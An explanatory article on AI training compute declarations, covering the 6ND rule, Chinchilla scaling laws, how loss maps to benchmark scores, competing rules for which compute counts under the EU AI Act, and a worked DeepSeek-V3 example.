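# What a training compute declaration must contain to support capability prediction

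## How training compute is used to predict what a model can do

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

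In a compute declaration, a developer or a state reports how much compute went into a model, along with the facts needed to interpret that number. The reader, who may be a regulator, an inspector or a rival, uses the declaration to estimate what the model can do.

Readers often have to make that estimate without access to the model, sometimes before it exists. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, think that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run starts. Once the model exists, its developer may keep it secret for commercial or security reasons, and a rival state can expect even less access. Regulators also have too few people to test every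 model thoroughly. Compute is useful in these conditions because a developer can estimate it in advance and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler still regard it as an imperfect proxy, useful mainly for picking out models that deserve closer study.

Predicting what a model can do from its training compute takes three steps. The first estimates the model's average error, called the loss, from the amount of compute and how it is split between model size and training data. The second uses the loss to estimate scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The third uses those scores as an indication of what the model can do in practice. The earlier steps are considerably more reliable than the later ones.

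### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, often many billions of them, arranged in layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that changes the weights afterwards, such as further training on example answers or rewards for good ones. The formulas below describe only pre-training. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened as developers rely more on later stages.

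The number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) determine the amount of arithmetic in pre-training. For each token, the computer carries out a forward pass and a backward pass.

In the forward pass, the model turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass of a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

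The computer then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and works back through the layers to find how the weights should change. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and on the layer's inputs. It uses the second result to do the same calculations for the layer before. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts each calculation at roughly the same number of FLOP as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token. Updating the weights adds very little, because the computer does it only once per batch, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

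Together the two passes take 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and over the whole of training:

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the rule for transformers, the standard design of language models. They left out part of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, because it is small unless the text is very long. For a model as wide as Chinchilla, which appears below, their formula puts this extra work level with the 2N of the forward pass at a length of about 98,000 tokens. For ordinary lengths the shortcut is good. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the value of 6ND.

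### From FLOP to loss

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about one in seven, on a geometric average.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law as parameters, data or compute grow. Formulas fitted to these trends are called scaling laws. Doubling the parameters, for instance, multiplied the loss by about 0.95 when data was not the limit. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens, but this recommendation was later superseded.

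Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. This made short runs perform worse than they could have, so adding parameters seemed to help more than adding data.

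From their runs Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that now goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

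Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Most of the loss is the fixed term. Model size and data together account for only about 0.25 of the loss, so differences in the second decimal place matter.

The published constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

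L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original Chinchilla formula was inaccurate for two reasons. The fitting program had stopped too early, which the Chinchilla team confirmed, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. The new fit relies on points read off a graph, which adds an error of around 0.01 in loss, but it removes a contradiction in the original paper. The old constants implied that compute was best used at about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods and Chinchilla's own design pointed to about 20.

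That ratio describes compute-optimal training, the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of pre-training compute. Because C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens to use the same compute. As model size increases, the parameter penalty falls and the data penalty rises, and the optimal size is the one that minimizes their sum. The optimal number of parameters grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), which is close to the square root of C when the two exponents are nearly equal. With the corrected constants and Chinchilla's compute, the optimum is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose.

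The 20-to-1 rule has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same designs, but that the rule holds with either set of counts. The rule only describes how to use training compute efficiently, though. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many developers deliberately go far above 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes little compute to run.

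The formula's predictions are much less certain for runs larger than those used to fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from earlier work and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the usual fitting method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run in each set. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits. Part of the spread came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data even two nearly perfect fits differed 75-fold. This matters for declarations because the models of most concern are so large. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the level to which Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold, uses 170 times as much compute as Chinchilla's.

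### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss matters to most readers mainly as a way to predict benchmark scores. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the traditional method as fitting one curve from compute to loss and a second from loss to the benchmark score. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives an example close to what the reader of a declaration would do. It takes the parameter and training token counts of known models, computes each model's loss with the Chinchilla formula, and fits a curve from those losses to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

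The second curve is usually S-shaped. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give the simple reason. A weak model has a high loss and guesses at random, so on questions with four options it scores about 25% however weak it is. A strong model has a low loss and cannot score above 100%. The score has to climb from one level to the other in between, and they describe the climb with the formula

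score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where L₀ is the loss at the midpoint. The curve is steepest there, with a slope of a × k/4, ignoring the sign. Close to either end, a small error in the loss hardly affects the predicted score. Near the middle the same error can shift it by many points.

Accuracy on questions that need a written answer follows a similar curve for a different reason, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose an answer is T tokens long and every token must be right. If l is the model's loss on those tokens above the unavoidable minimum, the chance of getting one token right is about e^(−l), and the chance of getting them all right is e^(−lT). For an answer of 50 tokens, a loss of 0.10 gives a success rate of 0.7%. At 0.05 the rate is 8%, at 0.02 it is 37%, and at 0.01 it is 61%. The calculation wrongly treats the tokens as independent,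 but it shows how a steady fall in loss can leave the success rate near zero for a long time and then raise it sharply. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving l takes about 90 times the compute. That figure matches the original Chinchilla constants, while the corrected ones give about 50.

The table compares Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, to show roughly how large the problem is. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to use the same compute as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. The losses come from putting each model's N and D into the two versions of the formula.

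| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Loss, published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Loss, corrected constants | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

With the published constants, a loss difference of less than 0.06 corresponds to 7.6 points on MMLU, or about 1.3 points for every 0.01. With the corrected constants, the ratio is closer to 3 points for every 0.01. This comparison uses only two models, and DeepMind also changed the training algorithm and the tokenizer between them. Even so, the two versions of the formula differ by almost 0.04 on Chinchilla's loss, which is more than half of the gap between the models under the published constants. A reader who took the loss from one version and the score curve from the other could easily be wrong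 by five points.

The S-curve also depends on things the loss does not capture, such as the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even when their sizes and designs differ, but only if the mix of training data stays the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports large differences in the curve between datasets and fits a separate curve for each. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the particular wrong options, not only to the right one.

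Hard benchmarks are also difficult to predict because small models' scores can stay at zero until some point of emergence, as *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, and those zeros don't show where scores will start to rise. In practice, the results of the two-step method vary widely. Bhagia and colleagues predicted two models' scores to within about 4 points on average, whereas Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed.

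### From scores to practical ability

A benchmark score still does not describe what someone can do with a model. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single task, but a regulator worried about cyberattacks, for example, needs a prediction for one kind of task.

Real work also tends to take many steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a ten-step job 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. A five-point gain on a benchmark may therefore matter much more to one user than to another. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants each piece to be correct, so the benefit of a better model disappears as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over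 ever longer tasks, so better models continue to be more useful. The same declaration would support different conclusions about the two uses, so a reader has reason to decide which ability is at issue before making any estimate.

### How a headline figure misleads

Many declarations and news reports reduce all this to a headline figure, a single total of training FLOP. It can mislead in two ways.

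The reader may not know what the declarer counted. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, says that AI research has no norm for reporting compute. It recommends reporting a figure for the final training run, though it says that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous. Erben and colleagues likewise find no standard method that works across different designs and ways of training. Even one well-documented run can have several totals. For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, its developers' figure was 5.76 × 10^23, and a more detailed count by Hoffmann and colleagues was 6.3 × 10^23. Some software tools also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

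The other problem is that the same number of FLOP can produce very different models, even when everyone agrees on the count. Gopher and Chinchilla had nominally equal budgets but scored 7.6 points apart on MMLU. The gap between their 6ND values explains little of this, since training Gopher on enough extra tokens to close that gap would have lowered its predicted loss by only about 0.01. Most of the difference came from how each budget was split between parameters and tokens, which a FLOP total does not show. Bhagia and colleagues make the same point about small models with very long training runs, which a FLOP figure cannot distinguish from compute-optimal models.

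## Deciding which computation counts: failed runs, experiments and synthetic data

Anyone declaring a model's training compute first has to decide which computation to count. Before the run that produces the released model, the developer has usually tried out ideas on smaller models, abandoned some runs, and used other models to write or filter the training data. Developers and regulators disagree about how much of this earlier compute to attribute to the released model.

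Four sets of rules show the range of opinion. The oldest is *Measuring Training Compute* (2024), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Erben and colleagues extended it in a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on counting compute under the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles that are not tied to any one law and compares them with the Commission's draft of spring 2025. The table below uses the final version, which differs from that draft in several ways according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick.

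| Work | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them | Count |
| Exploratory research | No separate rule | Leave out | Leave out | Grey area; explain the choice |
| Data filtering | No rule | Leave out | Not named, but the general rule suggests counting it | Count, unless it only reduces risks |
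| Synthetic data | No rule | Leave out if other projects could reuse it | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Count, unless it was already openly available |
| Reward models | No rule | Count running them; count training them only if they learn alongside the main model | Leave out training them | Count |
| Evaluations | No rule | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless they only reduce risks |
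| Safety training | No exemption | Count | Count | Leave out if it does not also improve abilities |
| Tolerance | 5% for approximations | 20% for minor items | 30% for errors in the estimate | Reasonable estimates, with reasons |

Synthetic data is text or other data that a model has generated. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so that the second model can learn which answers are better.

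The Commission defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, a developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, apart from listed exceptions. For other general-purpose models, the developer counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the weights. A declaration that cites the Commission's guidelines therefore has to state which definition it follows.

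### The conflict over synthetic data

Suppose a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Under the Commission's rules, the developer counts the compute used to generate all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the 10. Erben and colleagues would exclude that compute as long as other projects could use the same samples, and would count only the compute used to train the new model on them.

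Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data to text written by people. A developer can store it, sell it or train several models on it, and an inspector can't easily tell which parts of a dataset came from a model. They also point out that the compute needed to generate a sample depends on how strictly the developer selects. If one developer keeps one answer in 10 and another keeps one in 100, the second uses ten times as much compute per sample kept, even if both end up with the same text. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act supports counting this compute. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in the cumulative total.

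The Commission's rule has some odd effects. The compute used to generate a dataset is excluded as a failed experiment if the developer discards the whole dataset as useless, but it is counted in full if the developer keeps a tenth of the data. The rule also exempts publicly accessible data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing the dataset, without changing the model. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest an exception for anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example within the previous six months.

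### The two test questions and the 20% rule

No list of techniques stays complete for long, so Erben and colleagues offer two questions for unclear cases:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does the computation create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the compute counts.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the result took about 10^11, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts as training compute because it produced games that were useful for matching the program's current strength. The same reasoning applies to the rollouts that language models generate during reinforcement learning.

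Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a harder case. In one stage of post-training, it learned to prefer the better of two answers. Its developers collected answers from a pool of models and from Tülu itself, and had another model grade them. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate and grade the answers, because others could reuse the graded answers. They count the training itself and the compute used to calculate how likely an earlier version of Tülu was to give each answer, since no other model could use those numbers. But a strict reading of the question about the model's current state would include the answers that Tülu generated. Erben and colleagues instead base their decision on whether another project could reuse the output, and a declarer would do better to ask that directly.

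The 20% rule lets developers avoid tracking every minor item. A developer may leave out the details of any operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute, provided it certifies that they do. The regulator can still ask for a particular item. Erben and colleagues derived the figure from the error in compute estimates. The two usual ways of estimating a run's compute give results that differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of the two results therefore differs from each by a factor of √1.4, or about 1.18, which they rounded up to 20%.

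Under the 20% rule, the true total could be up to 1.25 times the itemised amount. That difference hardly affects a prediction of loss, but the missing items may affect capability more than their share of compute suggests. The stage of Tülu's training described above used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute for the whole model, and raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. A declarer who uses the rule should at least name the techniques left out of the itemised amount.

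### How much compute goes to experiments

The largest amounts at stake are in experiments and discarded runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on the final runs of their released models with their total compute spending on research and development:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
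|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

These are rough estimates. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock market listing documents, but Epoch AI compiled OpenAI's from press reports of figures the company had shown investors. For the final runs, Denain and Wu mostly had to convert estimated FLOP into dollars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12% without them.

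The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's other work performed half as many FLOP per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of total FLOP. Even so, a declared total that included everything could easily be several times larger than one that covered only the final run.

### Arguments for narrow and broad counting

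The main argument for a narrow count is that it measures the computation that shaped the weights. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare failed experiments to earlier published research, which also helps developers but which nobody adds to a model's total. If two developers trained identical models in the same way, but one found the method through a year of experiments and the other read about it, a narrow count would give both models the same figure. A broad count would make the first model's figure several times larger.

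A narrow count is also easier to carry out. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the Commission's draft, calls it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the synthetic parts of a dataset, and notes that a whole synthetic dataset rarely ends up in the final training data. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute. This objection is strong for data that a developer bought or collected years ago, but weaker for new data that the developer generates itself, since a fair estimate needs only the size of the generating model and the number of tokens it produced, including discarded ones.

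Casper and colleagues argue for a broad count because narrow rules are easy to exploit. If only the final run counts, a developer can lower its figure by moving work to an earlier stage, such as generating and selecting data or training a teacher model whose outputs the final model learns from. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it.

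Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute even when nobody is trying to avoid a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 was about 25% of the model's pre-training compute, though it calls this a relatively extreme case. It also notes that developers now use models to build whole training environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, which current rules do not clearly cover.

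Even the broadest compute count omits the work of people who write training text, which costs money but takes no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for compute and cost.

Casper and colleagues also want to exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to cut back on it. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that improves abilities, and the same training may do both. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require a justification that a regulator can audit. For a reader trying to predict ability, Erben and colleagues have the better argument, because safety training changes the weights whatever its purpose and the reader needs to know about it.

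### One project with several totals

The ledger below is for an invented project, with figures chosen to resemble the estimates above. The model has 130 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the final pre-training run. One trillion of those tokens were synthetic, selected from 5 trillion that the developer generated with its own 200-billion-parameter model. Generating all 5 trillion took 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Running a 1-billion-parameter filter over 50 trillion tokens of raw text took another 10^23 FLOP.

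| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.7 |
| Safety training | 0.1 |
| Running the reward model | 0.1 |
| Training the reward model | 0.1 |
| Generating the synthetic data that was kept | 0.4 |
| Generating the synthetic data that was discarded | 1.6 |
| Filtering the data | 0.1 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 0.1 |
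| A pre-training run abandoned a third of the way through | 2.6 |
| Exploratory experiments | 20.0 |
| Everything | 33.6 |

Each set of rules gives a different total for this project. The calculation assumes that the reward model was finished before the main model began to learn from it, that the final run started from scratch after the abandoned one, and that the safety training and the tests for dangerous abilities qualify for the exemption that Casper and colleagues propose.

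| Rules | Total (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 8.6 |
| Erben and colleagues | 8.7 |
| Erben and colleagues, using the 20% rule | 7.8 |
| European Commission | 10.8 |
| European Commission, if the synthetic data were public | 8.8 |
| Casper and colleagues, without exploratory experiments | 13.4 |
| Casper and colleagues, with exploratory experiments | 33.4 |

The largest total for this model is more than four times the smallest. The Commission's total is above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only because it includes the discarded samples. Without them it would be 9.2 × 10^24. The exploratory experiments are also hard to assign to one model, because a developer often uses the same findings for several. If this developer released two models based on the same research, it could split the 20.0 between them or count it twice. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of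 this kind is unavoidable.

### Which total to use for prediction

The compute total serves different purposes in a legal threshold and in a prediction. The European Commission explains that developers have extra duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, but a developer can argue that its model lacks the most advanced abilities, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties. A rough count is therefore adequate for the threshold, but the threshold must be hard to evade, which favours broad counting.

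A prediction needs the same kind of figure that its formula was built on. The Chinchilla formula uses the parameters and tokens of a single pre-training run, so the compute used for experiments doesn't affect its result. For the invented model, the corrected version gives a loss of about 1.92.

If a reader instead received only the figure of 33.4 × 10^24, took it for the final run, and assumed a model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the predicted loss would be too low by about 0.023. At the rate of 3 points per 0.01 from the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla, that error would overstate the MMLU score by about 7 points, although the rate may well differ for a stronger model. The Commission's total of 10.8 × 10^24 would lower the predicted loss by only about 0.006, which is less than the error in the formula. The choice between the Commission's rules and a narrow count can therefore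 determine whether the model passes the threshold while barely changing its predicted loss.

A reader who compares a declaration with a database of known models should count the same kinds of compute as the database. Epoch AI's estimates, for example, include pre-training and post-training compute but leave out synthetic data generation. If the reader includes it for the declared model and then uses a trend based on those estimates, the model will appear to have had more training than it did.

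The other lines are still informative. Experiments can lead to a better training method, so that the same final run produces a more capable model, and good synthetic data can have a similar effect. But Epoch AI says that researchers don't understand well how much each use of compute adds to a model's abilities, or how the uses interact. Adding the FLOP on these lines to the final run's total treats them as equivalent to ordinary pre-training, and nobody has shown that they are.

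The most useful declaration therefore itemizes the computation, so that a regulator can calculate the legal total and a reader can select the items needed for prediction. Casper and colleagues propose that developers describe each activity and its purpose, show the calculation, and explain any estimates or exemptions. For prediction, the declaration should also identify the computation that updated the final weights and separate pre-training from post-training. The entry for synthetic data should name the generating model and give the number of tokens generated and kept. If the developer cannot reconstruct how much computation its experiments used, it can leave that item blank and say so. The reader can still use the final run's computation to estimate the loss, but could not subtract an unknown amount of experimental computation from a single total.

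## Counting the operations: hardware records, utilisation and numerical precision

Once a developer has decided which work to include, it can count the operations in two ways. The hardware method starts from the chips and how long they ran, while the architecture method starts from the model and how much data it processed. The methods use different records, so readers can check one count against the other if the declaration gives both.

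### The hardware method

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed is the fastest rate of arithmetic that the manufacturer lists for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run achieved. In one worked example, the European Commission takes an image model that trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, and assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

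200,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The developer supplied the chip-hours, but the utilisation is a guess. At 30%, the total would be only 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as its guide to whether a model of this kind is general-purpose.

Chips in a large run never sustain their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training step of that model took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when chips were idle while others in the sequence finished their part. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, while Erben and colleagues put it at 20–60%.

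The hardware method covers any training technique, as long as the developer can record the use of the chips involved. It also reveals little about the model's design. But it can't easily separate two kinds of work that shared the same chips, and it misses work done elsewhere, such as answers bought from another company's model.

Detailed logs are also unwieldy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators instead accept the average number of chips, the average utilisation and the total time. Failures hardly change the total. While Meta was training Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, which reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

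### The architecture method

The architecture method multiplies the operations needed for each token by the number of tokens. For most language models this is the 6ND rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters process each token, and N counts only those. If the developer keeps some parameters fixed during a stage, each of those takes about 4 FLOP per token instead of 6, because the computer doesn't calculate how to change it.

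The 6ND rule leaves out a part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this part adds a fraction of about T/(12 × d) to the total, where T is the length in tokens and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For a model with a width of 16,384, it adds 4% at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072.

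The European Commission includes a version of this condition in a footnote but, apparently by mistake, compares the length with the number of parameters instead of the width. As written, the footnote would allow the shortcut for a model with a billion parameters even on texts several billion tokens long. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a practical guide to counting compute, uses the width.

Including some long texts in the training data may change the total compute only slightly. Erben and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more.

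The error in the 6N estimate can be larger for a mixture of experts, because using fewer parameters per token doesn't reduce the computation needed for attention. At a sequence length of 4,096 tokens, Zhao and colleagues put Llama 405B at 2,448 billion FLOP per token, less than 1% above its 6N value, and DeepSeek-V3 at 250 billion, 13% above its 6N value.

Developers can also count the operations with software called a profiler. Epoch AI advises caution because it found that profilers can overcount or undercount operations and omit some kinds entirely.

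### Recomputation and the two kinds of utilisation

The backward pass needs many of the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds a forward pass, which raises the arithmetic by a third, from 6N to 8N operations per token, without improving the model.

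There are therefore two measures of utilisation. Model FLOP utilisation counts only the operations that training the model requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chips execute. A run with full recomputation and a hardware FLOP utilisation of 52% has a model FLOP utilisation of 39%.

The European Commission lets developers leave out recomputation, and a reader predicting loss should leave it out too. The hardware formula then needs model FLOP utilisation. Using hardware FLOP utilisation, which counts recomputation, would overstate the total by up to a third, so a declaration should state which measure it uses.

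### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has enough detail to try both methods. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048. The H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers. If the chips had run at the 16-bit peak the whole time, they would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 6ND total implies a utilisation of about 35% against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak.

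Zhao and colleagues report two higher figures for utilisation, both against the 16-bit peak. The 38.9% figure includes only each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens, while the 43.7% figure also includes attention to later tokens, which the model never uses. The FLOP per token in the last row of the table below follow from their measured speed of 273 billion tokens a day.

| What is counted | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Utilisation, 16-bit peak | Utilisation, 8-bit peak |
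|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% | 19% |
| With the full attention grid | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 44% | 22% |

All three rows describe the same run at the same speed, and attention accounts for almost all of the difference between them. The middle row is the best estimate of the arithmetic the model needed.

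A wrong assumption about precision causes a much larger error. DeepSeek-V3 was trained mostly with 8-bit numbers, but its published utilisation of 39% is relative to the 16-bit peak speed. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the run's number format. A reader who followed that advice and multiplied the 8-bit peak by 39% would get 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct total. For a compute-optimal model of Chinchilla's size, doubling the compute lowers the predicted loss by about 0.018. At the earlier rate of 3 MMLU points per 0.01 of loss, this error would overstate the predicted score by about 5 points.

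Neither peak is quite right for this run, because it used 16-bit precision for attention, about 12% of the operations, and 8-bit precision for the rest. If each part ran at its own peak, the fastest possible average would be about 1,770 trillion FLOP per second. Utilisation was about 22% when measured against that figure. Any of these percentages gives the correct total when multiplied by the matching peak, so a declaration has to state both the percentage and the peak.

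Smaller projects often report even less. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one chip. Its developers didn't report the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

### How closely the two methods agree

The 20% rule is based on an average gap of 1.4-fold between the two methods across 23 models in Epoch AI's database. The standard deviation was 0.68, so the gap varied a lot from model to model. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and average them. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ.

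For a typical gap between the two estimates, the geometric and harmonic means differ by little more than 1%, so the choice between them hardly matters. If one estimate is ten times the other, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times, but then one of the estimates is probably wrong and the developer should find out why. Averaging can hide such a mistake. For DeepSeek-V3, the geometric mean of 3.3 × 10^24 and the mistaken 7.4 × 10^24 is 4.9 × 10^24, well above every total in the table.

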